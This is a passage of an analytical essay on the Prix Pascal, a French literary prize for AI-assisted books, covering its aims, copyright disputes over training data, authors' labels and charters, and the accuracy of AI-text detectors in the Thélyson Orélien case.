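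Perec's rule forced him to look beyond the first phrase that came to mind, whereas a model without such a rule tends to produce the likely phrase. An entrant could use a severe constraint to make the model's writing less predictable, and this may be the most useful thing she could borrow from Oulipo. She would deserve credit for choosing a good rule and recognising a good result, but not the credit Perec earned by struggling with his rule.

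### Defenders outside the prize

Italo Calvino, who later joined Oulipo, defended machine literature in his 1967 lecture "Cybernetics and Ghosts". He argued that writers already combine existing elements according to rules, as a machine would, and that a combination comes alive when it resonates with a reader. On this view, it matters little who or what did the combining. That would justify reading AI fiction, but it is a weak argument for a prize that honours an author, because Calvino was content to see the author disappear.

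The British novelist Jeanette Winterson made a different argument in The Guardian in March 2025, when she praised a short story about AI and grief that an OpenAI model had written. She prefers to call AI "alternative intelligence", and thinks people who will live alongside it should read it for its different way of seeing. Her argument is also hard to reconcile with the manifesto, because she values what is foreign to human authors, and the more an entrant directs and corrects the model, the less of that will remain. A single short story that a company picks to show off its model is also weak evidence of how well a model can write a book of 300,000 characters.

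Stephen Marche, a Canadian novelist and journalist, holds the view closest to the organisers'. He used language models to produce about 95 per cent of *Death of an Author*, a murder mystery he published in 2023. In The Atlantic he compared the work to hip-hop, whose producers build tracks from other people's recordings and need a wide knowledge of music more than skill on an instrument. Rie Kudan, the Akutagawa winner, used ChatGPT's words mainly for a chatbot's lines in her novel, where their origin is part of their meaning. She said after the award that she meant to go on using AI. Her book supports the use of AI passages in a human novel, which is a narrower case than one for a co-written book prize.

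Scholars have their own reasons to welcome books written with AI. In *Machines à écrire*, Gefen (2024) sees AI as an occasion to rethink originality, what a text or a work is, and whether only humans produce literature. These questions are worth asking, but scholars can ask them about bad books as well as good ones.

The jury president, Jacques Attali, appears less convinced about fiction than any of these writers. Internazionale reports that Attali, an economist and essayist who advised President Mitterrand, accepted the post on condition that the prize does not go to a novel. This probably explains why the Prix Pascal home page had begun to encourage non-fiction by 25 October. The condition also suits the argument from conception, since an essay's thesis survives rewording much better than a novel does. But if the condition stands, the engineer in Dakar cannot win with her village novel,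 even though she may enter it.

### People kept from the page

Marche's comparison raises a difficulty for the organisers' fourth aim, which is to admit people who lack the years of reading and writing he brought to the job. The organisers argue in their manifesto that command of written language, unlike imagination, depends on schooling, free time and the language spoken at home. They add that a disorder of written language, an illness or a disability can permanently prevent a person from writing without diminishing what they have to tell.

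This is the most humane of their arguments, and it shows a real fault in a blanket ban, which would shut out a dyslexic novelist for using a chatbot to correct her spelling. There is also some evidence that weaker writers gain most. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that ideas from an AI improved the short stories of less creative writers the most, but also made the stories more alike.

However, helping a writer get words onto the page is different from helping to choose them. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, wrote *Le Scaphandre et le Papillon* (1997) after a stroke left him able to move little more than one eyelid. An assistant recited the alphabet, starting with the most common letters in French, and he blinked when she reached the one he wanted. This order used probability in a crude way to save him effort, but every word was still his. A language model would have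 spared him most of the blinking by proposing whole paragraphs. He might have welcomed that, but the book would have had less of the voice that some readers valued it for.

The same problem arises with the language spoken at home. A storyteller who thinks in Malinke could have a model turn her story into correct French. Ahmadou Kourouma, from Côte d'Ivoire, instead bent French to the patterns of Malinke in *Les Soleils des indépendances*. Paris publishers turned the novel down, a Montreal press published it in 1968, and it is now a classic of African literature in French. A model that favours probable French would tend to remove the patterns that made the book worth reading. A confident writer would reject those changes, but the people in the manifesto are supposed to lack confidence in their French.

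The tools lower one barrier to writing, but choosing and rejecting text still takes a trained ear. The contest adds other barriers by requiring a book-length manuscript and a declaration about models and agents. It also rewards new methods, which favours people who can program. The organisers could ask entrants, in confidence, about their schooling and health to find out whether the prize reaches the people they have in mind, but nothing on the entry pages suggests that they ask.

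### A yearly measurement

The organisers say that nobody knows the current state of AI writing, and that people argue from a few examples chosen to suit their conclusions. A yearly prize with the same criteria and jurors from the same professions would yield observations that can be compared from year to year. After a few editions, these would show what the texts have become, how fast they are changing and what share is due to the machine.

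They are right about the gap, but a prize is a poor way to fill it. The more entries there are, the better the winner is likely to be. Suppose jurors mark manuscripts out of 100, and the marks follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 entries would score about 65 on average, the best of 100 about 75 and the best of 1,000 about 82. If the prize became famous and entries rose from 100 to 1,000, the winner's score would rise by about seven points even if AI writing had not improved.

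A reader of these results would therefore first need to know the number of entries. Internazionale reported at the end of October, little more than a week after the opening, that a great many manuscripts had come in, but gave no figure.

Entrants also choose themselves. They may be mostly programmers one year and mostly retired teachers another, and the books will differ for that reason alone. The models will also change, and the jurors may too. The organisers already changed the criteria within the first week, when they admitted non-fiction and self-published books, and Attali's condition would change them again. Even if the written criteria stayed the same, they would become harder to meet every year, because the manifesto requires forms and methods that nobody has used before. A book that deserved to win in 2026 would have to lose in 2029 if other writers had copied its method by then,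 so a test of novelty can't be used to measure progress.

A better design would keep as much as possible constant. The organisers could fix twenty seeds and, each year, obtain three texts from each: one by a writer working alone, one by a writer directing a current model, and one by the model with a standard prompt and no further help. They would draw the writers at random from a large pool of volunteers. Several jurors would mark every text without knowing its origin. They would also mark twenty texts from earlier years, to show whether the jury had become harsher or more lenient. The difference in marks between the texts written with a directed model and those written by the model alone would indicate what human direction adds, and a log of every draft would show how much of the final wording came from the model.

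A juror could read all eighty texts in under fourteen hours if each were 15,000 characters long, which takes about ten minutes to read. Short texts would show little about how well anyone builds a whole book, so the organisers would also need a few long ones. This would be a research project with little appeal to an audience, but a prize could run alongside it. The organisers could also get much of the benefit with little effort by publishing each year's entry count, the jury's marks and the technical files of all entrants who agreed.

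### France and the cultural exception

Finally, the organisers argue that France is one of the few countries with both a first-rate literary tradition and an industry that designs its own AI models, but "n'a encore rien fait de cette rencontre" (has so far made nothing of the meeting). They also appeal to the *exception culturelle*, the principle that a work of art is not a commodity like any other and that the market alone should not decide its fate. France defended this principle in the trade negotiations of the early 1990s, chiefly on behalf of film and television. The same thinking supports public funding for the arts and the 1981 fixed book price law, which lets publishers set the price of a book and limits shops' discounts to 5 per cent. In their manifesto, the organisers ask for this protection to cover works written with AI, whose ownership French law has yet to settle.

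The first half of the argument is a good reason to hold a contest in French. Models learn largely from English text, and a jury that reads closely in French might notice failings that developers in California aren't looking for. The contest gives less support to French industry, because entrants may use any model, and a winner who worked with ChatGPT would mostly show that French writers depend on an American company.

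France protects books under the exception partly because good ones take a long time to write and often sell slowly. A model can draft a novel in an afternoon, which removes much of the reason for a subsidy, and a fund that paid for such novels would have less left for people who spend three years on one. Writers could fairly reply that the exception should protect them from quickly generated prose. The organisers have a better case for some books, such as an odd experimental work that took its author two years of prompting and rejecting and that no commercial publisher wants. Such a book needs support as much as a volume of poetry does. That would justify letting its author apply for a grant on the same terms as a poet, with both the work and the need for money open to scrutiny, but it would not justify the manifesto's proposal to protect everything written with these machines.

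## The case against: writers, consent and the market for books

Katie Dancey-Downs attacked the Prix Pascal in Prospect on 5 November 2026, about two weeks after it opened, calling it a "dispiriting provocation" at a time when writers are organising against machine-made novels. She argues that prizes exist to reward human writing, that AI companies trained their models on books without permission, that AI books are flooding the shops, and that an award makes all this look respectable. These complaints have different remedies. If every AI company paid every author, the complaint about permission would disappear, but writers would still face as many cheap competitors.

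She is too harsh on some of the rules. She says the technical file will prove that a machine did the writing, but the organisers don't ask entrants how much of the prose came from the model. She also suggests that anyone who types a prompt into ChatGPT could win. Such a person could enter, but the organisers say in their manifesto that producing a text this way proves nothing and earns no reward. If Jacques Attali's condition stands, the prize will not go to a novel. Her main objections still hold after these corrections, because most of them apply to an essay too.

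In France, the Académie Goncourt had already refused any involvement in an AI version of its prize. Euronews' *Prix Pascal* (2026) called the timing of the launch "problematic, to say the least", although the founders had probably been planning it since the summer. The main trade bodies, the Société des gens de lettres (SGDL) for authors and the Syndicat national de l'édition (SNE) for publishers, are not known to have taken a public position on the prize. Their dispute is with the AI companies, and it began well before October. In April, La Scam, a royalty society for documentary-makers and other authors, sent out *Appel à mobilisation face à l'IA générative* (2026), a call to defend artists' rights against AI.

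### Prizes as a reward for craft

Prizes direct readers' attention to people who have spent years learning to do something difficult. For a first novelist, a place on a longlist may be the only reward for four years of writing in the evenings. If juries gave the same honours to books whose prose came from a model, young writers would have less reason to put in those years, and readers would eventually have fewer good novelists.

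This is a good argument for keeping AI-generated novels out of the Goncourt, but a weaker one against a separate contest, which takes no places on another prize's list. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades, and human tournaments forbid players to consult them. Programs have had their own world championship since 1974, and in 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could use a computer. People still learn chess and watch humans play it.

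The German photographer Boris Eldagsen made a similar case for separation in 2023. He won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an image he had made with AI, then refused the award. He said that he had entered to start a discussion and that AI images should not compete with photographs. His argument supports having a separate prize for novels written with AI, as the Prix Pascal is.

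Critics can reply that separation works in chess because arbiters can enforce it by searching players for phones, while a literary jury can't check a manuscript for AI in the same way. Chess programs also don't compete with grandmasters for customers, whereas novels written with AI are sold alongside other novels. The founders first wanted an AI Goncourt, which would have put the name of France's most famous literary prize on both kinds of book. The academy had good reason to refuse that, even if it has no reason to object to the prize they created instead.

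### How a book gets into a language model

A developer needs trillions of words to train a large model. Programs copy much of this text from public web pages, but books are especially useful because they are edited and stay coherent over hundreds of pages. A company can license books from publishers, buy and scan them, use works that are out of copyright, or download them from pirate libraries. Its engineers convert each file to plain text, remove duplicates and add the result to the text that the model learns to predict. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages from a book, especially ones that appeared many times in the training text, although it doesn't contain the book as a file.

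For years, authors could only guess whether their books had gone through this process. In 2023 The Atlantic published a searchable database of Books3, a collection of about 183,000 pirated books that Meta and others had used for training. Many novelists found their books in it.

One book makes very little difference to a model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and a 50,000-word novel comes to perhaps 75,000 tokens, or one part in 200 million. A novelist acting alone therefore has no bargaining power when refusing permission, which is why authors have turned to class actions, trade bodies and legislation.

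Anna Ganley, chief executive of the Society of Authors, the British writers' union, makes the broadest objection. She writes in *CEO Blog* (2026) that there can never be "any truly ethical use of generative AI", because developers trained the models on copyright works without permission or payment, and because the technology harms the environment and disempowered communities. On that view, every entrant to the Prix Pascal benefits from a wrong done to other writers.

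### What Anthropic paid for

The largest payment to authors so far comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude is among those the Prix Pascal accepts. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in California. On 20 July 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

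The case shows that a leading AI company pirated books on an enormous scale, but not that Claude learned to write from those copies, although critics often cite it as proof that AI companies trained on stolen books. Anthropic paid because it had downloaded and kept copies from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Judge William Alsup had earlier held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it has stated that no part of either collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. The case also does not settle the moral question, since an author who sold a company one copy of a novel for $20 did not agree to help build a machine that writes novels.

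Each writer receives a modest sum. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims on 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, which leaves about $3,127 per work after fees and costs. If a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher takes half by default, so the author gets about $1,560. The British publisher Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, would receive about $21 million at that split. Only books with a registered US copyright qualified, which probably excluded most French novels.

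The settlement did not end the dispute. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits. By early September, two law firms' groups had appealed over fees, and an author had filed a notice of appeal over the terms, which could delay payment. The settlement covers only Anthropic's copying up to 25 August 2025. Authors can still sue over what its models produce, so the settlement would not protect a publisher that printed a Prix Pascal winner written with Claude if the model had reproduced a page of someone's novel.

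### The dispute in France

In March 2025 three groups representing French publishers and authors (the SNE, the SGDL and SNAC, a smaller authors' union) sued Meta in Paris. They accused it of using copyrighted books on a massive scale to train its models without permission, and demanded that it remove the data. The Prix Pascal lists Meta's LLaMA among the models entrants may use.

The American ruling on purchased books rests on fair use, a flexible exception that French law does not have. Since 2019, European Union law has instead allowed companies to copy works for computer analysis, known as text and data mining, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. Lawyers disagree about whether this exception covers training models that write. If it does, an author's silence counts as permission, which is not what writers mean by consent. Even then, the exception would not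 cover pirated copies.

An author who sues also has to show that the company used her book, and usually only the company knows. Senator Laure Darcos has proposed a bill to shift this burden. Its single article, quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), would have courts in civil cases presume that an AI provider used a work if a clue in the system's development, deployment or output makes that plausible. The provider could rebut this with evidence. For example, if a novelist showed the court that a chatbot could continue a scene from her book almost word for word, the company would have to show that it had not used the book.

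The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly has twice run out of time to debate it. The first time was in June (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale : le non-examen de la PPL Darcos*). On 18 November the Assembly's cultural affairs committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The Socialist group had reserved time for the bill the next day, but the deputies did not reach it.

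The technology industry opposes the bill. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) names Mistral and the trade body Afnum among its opponents. Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) reports an industry warning that some models could leave France, though the companies gave no example. Journal du Net's opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) raises a more serious objection, that the law would multiply lawsuits, penalise French AI and require companies to prove a negative.

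The difficulty of that proof would depend on the company's records. A developer that kept a full list of its training texts could search it for the novel. One without a list would have trouble, but that would be the result of its own choice. Cases based on weak clues would be harder. A chatbot may know a novel's plot from reviews and its first line from the many web pages that quote it, even if its developer never held a copy. If courts accepted such clues, companies would face claims over nearly every well-known book. Requiring the chatbot to reproduce long passages found only in the book would make the presumption fair, but it would then help few authors.

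The bill is meant to help French authors find out whether AI companies used their books. France's best-known AI company is fighting it, which also complicates the organisers' hope of bringing French literature and French AI together.

### The same models for research

The consent objection applies beyond the Prix Pascal. A novelist who asks ChatGPT how trams ran in Lisbon in 1938 uses the same model, trained on the same books, as an engineer in Dakar who has it draft her chapters. If using a model is wrong because of how its developer trained it, both are doing wrong. In a 2025 survey of 258 published British novelists for the University of Cambridge, Clementine Collett found that about a third used AI in their work, mostly for tasks such as looking up information.

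Critics could answer that the engineer does more damage, because her book competes with the novels that went into the model, while a fact about trams does not. That difference is real, but it concerns the market rather than consent. It is also less clear-cut than it looks, since the novelist might otherwise have bought a history of Lisbon. Historians did not give permission for their work to be used either, so someone who rejects the prize only because of consent should also reject using AI for research, as Ganley's words imply.

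The organisers can't answer the objection just by pointing out that others are guilty too. They already ask each entrant to name her model, so they could reserve a category for models trained only on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, such as the small language models made by Pleias, a Paris company. Or they could at least publish what the developer of each finalist's model has disclosed about its training data. The prose in the reserved category would probably be worse, because Pleias's models are far smaller than Claude or ChatGPT. But it would do more for French AI than a contest that an entrant can win with an American model, and it would remove one of the critics' arguments.

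### Cheap books and writers' incomes

Models write quickly, and online shops can list any number of books. Dancey-Downs describes Amazon as "awash" with novelty books, romances and self-help titles generated entirely by AI, but gives no number. In September 2023 Amazon began asking people who use its self-publishing service to declare AI-generated text to the company, but it does not pass this information on to customers. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the number of such books with detectors, so any count would be uncertain. The same month, Amazon limited each account to three new books a day. That still allows 1,095 a year, which suggests the scale of publishing the company was trying to stop.

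These books can hurt other writers even if few people buy them. They fill search results, so that a reader looking for a guide to a rare illness has to get past dozens of worthless ones. Some sellers also impersonate real authors. In 2023 the American publishing expert Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and that she believed were AI-generated. This is fraud, and shops should remove such books whatever their view of AI fiction.

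AI books can also reduce what novelists earn from subscription services. Amazon's Kindle Unlimited pays authors from a monthly fund according to the number of pages customers read. Suppose the fund is €1 million and customers read 200 million pages. Each page then earns half a cent, and a novelist with 100,000 pages read gets €500. If customers read another 50 million pages of AI books, the rate falls to 0.4 cents and she gets €400, although she has lost no readers. Amazon could prevent this by increasing the fund, but she has no control over its size.

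In Collett's survey, 39 per cent of the novelists said that AI had already reduced their income, and 85 per cent expected it to do so in future. Respondents considered romance writers the most exposed, followed by writers of thrillers and crime. Davies (2026), in *Human Authored*, repeats a claim that nearly 60 per cent of UK authors call their career unsustainable because of unregulated AI, but does not name the survey behind it.

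These figures are good evidence of writers' fears but weaker evidence of AI's effects. A novelist whose royalties have fallen can't tell why. British authors' earnings were falling long before ChatGPT. Surveys for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society put the median income of people who write as their main occupation at £12,330 in 2006 and £7,000 in 2022. Because writing already paid badly, even a small further loss from AI could force people out, but the surveys don't isolate how much of the recent decline AI caused.

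Writers are divided over these tools, and some use them. In 2025 the book-promotion company BookBub surveyed more than 1,200 authors, many of them self-published, and about 45 per cent said they used generative AI. That is a higher share than among Collett's novelists, which makes sense because self-published authors have to write their own blurbs and advertisements as well as their books. Most of the AI users in BookBub's survey did not tell their readers.

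The Prix Pascal adds very little to the number of AI books. It will help one manuscript a year into print, while a single Amazon account could publish three a day. Its decision to admit books already on sale there is harder to defend, because it gives free publicity to people selling AI books, whether or not they tell their customers that AI was used. The organisers could easily fix this by requiring every self-published entry to disclose the use of AI on its sales page.

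### A label for human work

Some writers have responded by labelling their own books. In March 2026 the Society of Authors launched its "Human Authored" logo, developed with its American counterpart, the Authors Guild, which had started a similar scheme in 2025. Registration is free, and authors can put the logo on the back cover, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026). The author and forester Hemery (2026), who has registered his latest books, describes the logo as a trust mark with a public register.

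To use the logo, an author signs a declaration that a generative model did not produce the work. *AI and Copyright*, a summary of the scheme by the law firm Wiggin, notes that authors may still use AI for spelling and grammar checks, brainstorming and research. An AI-assisted book can therefore carry the logo. Orélien says he used AI only for research. If so, he could have signed the declaration, although the Académie Goncourt's statement against texts made "with the assistance of AI" might exclude his book.

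The scheme relies on the author's word, and Boréal had much the same from Orélien, who assured it more than once that he had never used AI. A signature does force an author to answer a specific question, and someone who signs falsely can't later claim to have misunderstood a casual conversation. But it won't stop a determined liar, who then gains a logo that honest writers have made valuable. Readers also can't conclude anything from a book without the logo, because most human authors have never registered.

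The label and the Prix Pascal both depend on authors' declarations about their use of AI, which nobody can easily check. An author who wants the label has a reason to understate that use, while an entrant to the prize has a reason to overstate it. If such labels and prizes became common, readers would at least know something about the books written with the least AI and the most.

Writers also campaigned over the law. In March 2026 thousands of authors put their names to *Don't Steal This Book*, a paperback whose text is a list of those names. The list fills 88 pages, and the next 86 are blank to represent what the campaigners say will remain if the British government legalises the use of books to train AI without permission. About a week later, the government scrapped its proposed copyright exception for AI training, which the Society of Authors called a "hard-won moment" in a headline.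 The book can only have played a small part, since authors had been lobbying ministers for well over a year, but the outcome shows that organised writers can influence the rules on training.

### The charter that lasted a week

The society's next initiative, an international charter on AI launched on 14 October, went badly. *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026) presents the charter as a "small step" towards defining responsible use. The authors' societies of Australia and New Zealand, the Writers' Union of Canada and the British publisher Alma Books had also signed. Ganley said the signatories were acting "in the vacuum of any meaningful policy from governments", according to *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’* (Albanese, 2026).

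Publishers, agents and prize bodies could sign the Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*. Signatories would publish a policy on their use of AI, assess the risks of each use, and ask creators' consent before training a model on their work or using AI to make new work from it. They would disclose AI-generated content wherever it formed a material part of a book, and would expect authors to do the same. Where they could, they would favour developers that license their training data.

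Members were furious. The novelist KJ Charles wrote Ganley a letter of protest and posted it online. In her introduction to it, she complained that, as far as she could see, none of the authors' bodies behind the charter had consulted their members. In *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*, Charles argues that the charter concedes that ethical use is possible, which the society denies. She writes that publishers who want to replace staff with AI already know people will lose their jobs, and a voluntary text won't change their minds. Without checks or penalties, she argues, it would let them "virtue-wash" what they were going to do anyway.

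Ganley had apologised the day after the launch for failing to explain the charter's purpose. She argued in her defence that people in publishing were already using AI "in the shadows", where nobody could monitor it, and that authors needed public commitments from them. The Society of Authors then surveyed its members. Its *AI Charter feedback form* gives dropping the word "ethical" from the charter's title as an example of a change. The society withdrew on 21 October, and Davis (2026), in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, announced a discussion of the next steps at the annual general meeting on 19 November. Also on 21 October, the Prix Pascal's founders announced their prize and Boréal dropped Orélien.

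Charles was right that a publisher could sign the charter, change nothing and advertise itself as ethical. But some of the commitments were concrete, and an author would be better off if her publisher had promised in writing to ask before feeding her manuscript to a model. The charter failed in large part because of the word "ethical". A plain disclosure agreement with an independent check might have survived.

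### Does a prize make AI writing respectable?

Ganley's argument about shadows resembles that of the Prix Pascal organisers, who say AI is already in manuscripts, "often in silence". Charles's objection also applies to the prize. A jury, a ceremony and the name of Pascal could give AI writing a standing it hasn't earned, and publishers who want cheaper books could cite the winner as proof that readers and critics accept them.

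The prize deceives nobody, because entrants declare that they used AI and everyone who hears of the winner will know that a model helped to write the book. This fully answers the charge of dishonesty that turned the French press against Orélien, so it is unfair to treat the prize as a continuation of that scandal.

Openness doesn't answer objections like Charles's, which are about approval rather than deceit. People can object to a practice even when nobody hides it, and a public award may do more to normalise it than secret use does. The effect depends on the award's prestige, and in its first autumn the Prix Pascal had very little. The Goncourt had turned it away, it had announced no publisher, and most of the coverage concerned its connection to a scandal. Attali's name helps, but he has reportedly ruled out giving the prize to a novel, so his involvement does little to endorse AI fiction.

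The effect would be larger if an established house published the winner and the book sold well. Publishers might then commission similar books and pay writers less to direct a model than they now pay them to write. The organisers could reduce that risk by requiring any publishing deal they arrange to include fair terms for the author and a clear notice of AI use on the cover. They have promised to look for a publisher but have said nothing about the terms.

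## What can be proved about how a book was written

Juries and publishers that doubted an author in 2026 tested the finished prose, usually with an AI detector, or asked for drafts, notes and computer files. The best detectors are more accurate than their reputation suggests, at least on English prose written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. A novel that someone wrote and then reworked with a chatbot is much harder to classify.

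### How a detector learns

Pangram, the American detector that Orélien's accusers used, is a classifier, a neural network that gives each text a score. Its engineers train it on texts whose origin they know, adjusting its numerical settings until human texts get low scores and AI texts get high ones. If all the human examples were novels and all the AI examples were business emails, the network would learn to tell novels from emails instead of human writing from AI writing. To prevent this, the engineers take a human story about, say, a shipwreck, have a language model write another of similar length on the same subject, and train the classifier on both.

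They then run the half-trained classifier over a much larger body of human writing and collect the false positives, the human texts it labels as AI. To avoid such errors, they generate an AI counterpart for each of these texts and train the classifier again. According to the company's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), simply training on millions of examples does not work. Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, calls avoiding false positives one of the most important parts of the company's work.

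GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram, relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. AI prose tends to have low perplexity because language models favour likely words. But a famous text can also have low perplexity, because it appeared many times in the model's training data. That may be why Victor Hugo's writing failed a detection test in an informal experiment described by Loupia (2026) in *IA & littérature*. Pangram, which does not use perplexity, rated Maupassant and Baudelaire 100 per cent human. Clavey (2026), in *IA et littérature*, reports that X users also circulated faked Pangram results for Hugo and Mary Shelley, so screenshots of classics flagged as AI deserve some suspicion.

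If a detector gives each text a score *s* from 0 to 1, someone must choose a threshold *τ*, and the detector labels a text as AI when *s* ≥ *τ*. The false positive rate is the share of human texts labeled as AI, and the false negative rate is the share of AI texts labeled as human. Raising *τ* reduces the number of human texts wrongly labeled as AI but increases the number of AI texts the detector misses.

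The percentages in the newspapers come from Pangram, a detector that classifies a long text segment by segment and reports how much of it falls into each class. A result of 94 per cent therefore means that the detector attributed nearly all of the text to AI, not that there is a 94 per cent chance that the author cheated.

### How accurate detectors are

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from English novels. Four language models wrote a counterpart to each passage. On the novels, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human excerpts and missed none of the AI ones. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.45 per cent of the human excerpts and missed 3.2 per cent of the excerpts written by Claude Opus 4. RoBERTa, an older, free detector, wrongly flagged more than half of the human excerpts,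 so a report that "an AI detector" flagged a book means little unless it names the detector.

These results probably overstate the accuracy of all four detectors. Jabarian and Imas set each threshold at the value that worked best on the test texts. Their novels also came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, whose prose differs from that of a debut novel from 2026. Even with no errors in 1,000 excerpts, a detector's actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent.

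The research group Epoch AI ran a harder test in June 2026, using newer models and more recent writers. The test used 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Three models then wrote 297 passages from a basic prompt, and another 297 after being shown five samples of an author's work and told to imitate the style. Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught all those written from a basic prompt. It missed 30 of the imitations, including 25 of scientific writing but only one of the 99 of fiction. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 16 of the 165 human fiction passages.

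Epoch AI did not test AI prose that a person had edited by hand, though a careful novelist would probably work that way. In France, Legouge's *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero often recognise fully generated texts but disagree once a person and an AI have both worked on one. The "mixed" label that detectors use for such cases is much less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT. The "AI" label was rarely wrong, but Pangram's error rate rose considerably when "mixed" results also counted as AI use.

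Detection accuracy also depends on the language of the text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested version 4 of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should have been practically absent. Pangram flagged two, or about one in 10,000. On a benchmark of non-English texts, however, it caught only 71 per cent of the machine-written ones. If it performs similarly on French novels, a negative result is only weak evidence that the author didn't use AI. Nobody is known to have published a comparable false positive rate for French fiction, which an accused French novelist would need to challenge a positive result.

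Some people can also recognise AI prose. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked annotators to judge whether each of 300 English non-fiction articles was written by a human or by AI. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article. Annotators with little experience of such models did hardly better than guessing. This may explain how 800 Fnac jurors could read a novel closely without raising concerns, since Fnac chose them for their love of books, not their experience with language models. A jury could take the simple precaution of asking a few heavy users of these models to read its finalists.

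### What a flag is worth

A detector with a low error rate can still wrongly flag many human authors' work if AI wrote few of the texts it checks. Suppose a language model wrote 25 of the 500 novels published in a season. A detector that catches 95 per cent of AI novels will flag about 24 of those 25. How much a jury can trust a flag then depends on how often the detector wrongly flags the other 475.

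| False positive rate | AI novels flagged | Human novels flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 23.75 | 0.05 | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 23.75 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 2% | 23.75 | 9.5 | 71% |

At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, nine or ten innocent novelists would face an accusation every autumn. If a model had written only five of the 500 novels, the share of correct flags would fall to 91 per cent at the 0.1 per cent rate and to 32 per cent at the 2 per cent rate. The evidence on Pangram suggests the lower rates. But Epoch AI's fiction sample is too small to exclude a rate just under 2 per cent, and nobody has shown that the result for old English novels holds for new French ones.

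People often confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. *Scanning for Pangram errors* is by veryfineprint, a blogger who runs a romance-reading community and put more than two million words through the detector. The blogger takes Pangram's advertised false positive rate of one in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a one in 10,000 chance of being human. In the example above, with the same false positive rate, that chance is about one in 500, which is still very low but twenty times higher.

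Accusers can also go wrong by testing a book in pieces. A 50,000-word novel contains 100 passages of 500 words. If the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent per passage and errors fall at random, almost one human novel in ten will contain at least one flagged passage. An accuser looking for a suspicious passage could therefore find one in about 45 of the 475. But random error can't explain a novel in which nearly every passage is flagged. Either a model worded the text or something about the author's style misleads the detector throughout. Some of Orélien's defenders argued for the second explanation.

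### The detector evidence on Orélien

Clavey reports that Pangram rated several of the extracts tested by the anonymous X account 100 per cent AI. Other tests gave 94 per cent or figures above 90, according to *Thélyson Orélien nie avoir utilisé une IA pour écrire son roman* (2026), from the French news digest Yaktu. The account chose its own extracts and could have picked those that scored highest. But the newspaper Libération repeated the test with version 4 of Pangram and also got "entirely AI", with some passages classed as a mixture. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) adds that Pangram's maker had no doubt that the text contained AI prose, but acknowledged that statistical analysis leaves some uncertainty.

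An essay on "literary racial profiling", which Thomas summarises, argued that the detector was reacting to Orélien's creolised French. The worry is reasonable, because in 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers. But those detectors relied largely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and they flagged the essays because the vocabulary was plain and predictable. Creole turns of phrase ought to make French prose less predictable, so that kind of detector should be less likely to flag it. Pangram works differently, so neither the Stanford result nor this argument about predictability establishes how it treats Haitian French.

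Orélien's older texts provide a more direct test of whether his French causes false alarms. A French blogger ran 20 pieces he had written between 2010 and 2017 through the same detector, Pangram, which classed 14 as human, six as mixed and none as AI. If his French regularly caused false alarms, many of the 20 should have come out as AI. Chance could hide a small bias, but not one strong enough to explain the results for the novel. A detector that wrongly flagged one in ten of his texts would still flag none of 20 about one time in eight.

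The six mixed results partly support the defence. ChatGPT did not exist in 2017, so all six are errors unless someone revised the texts later. This high proportion may mean that something in his prose does confuse the detector, though the study of admissions essays also gives reason to expect such errors from the "mixed" label. The mixed passages that Libération found in the novel are therefore weak evidence, and the case against him rests on the passages that Pangram classed as fully AI.

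The comparison also assumes that Orélien wrote the older texts himself, and he probably did not write all of them. Bossa (2026) reports in *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* that he has admitted to plagiarizing after he arrived in Quebec in 2010. The blogger's sample comes from the same years. The 2013 column that he adapted from a Philippine newspaper would reveal little about his own style. If several of the 14 human results belong to such texts, the sample contains less of his own writing than it appears to.

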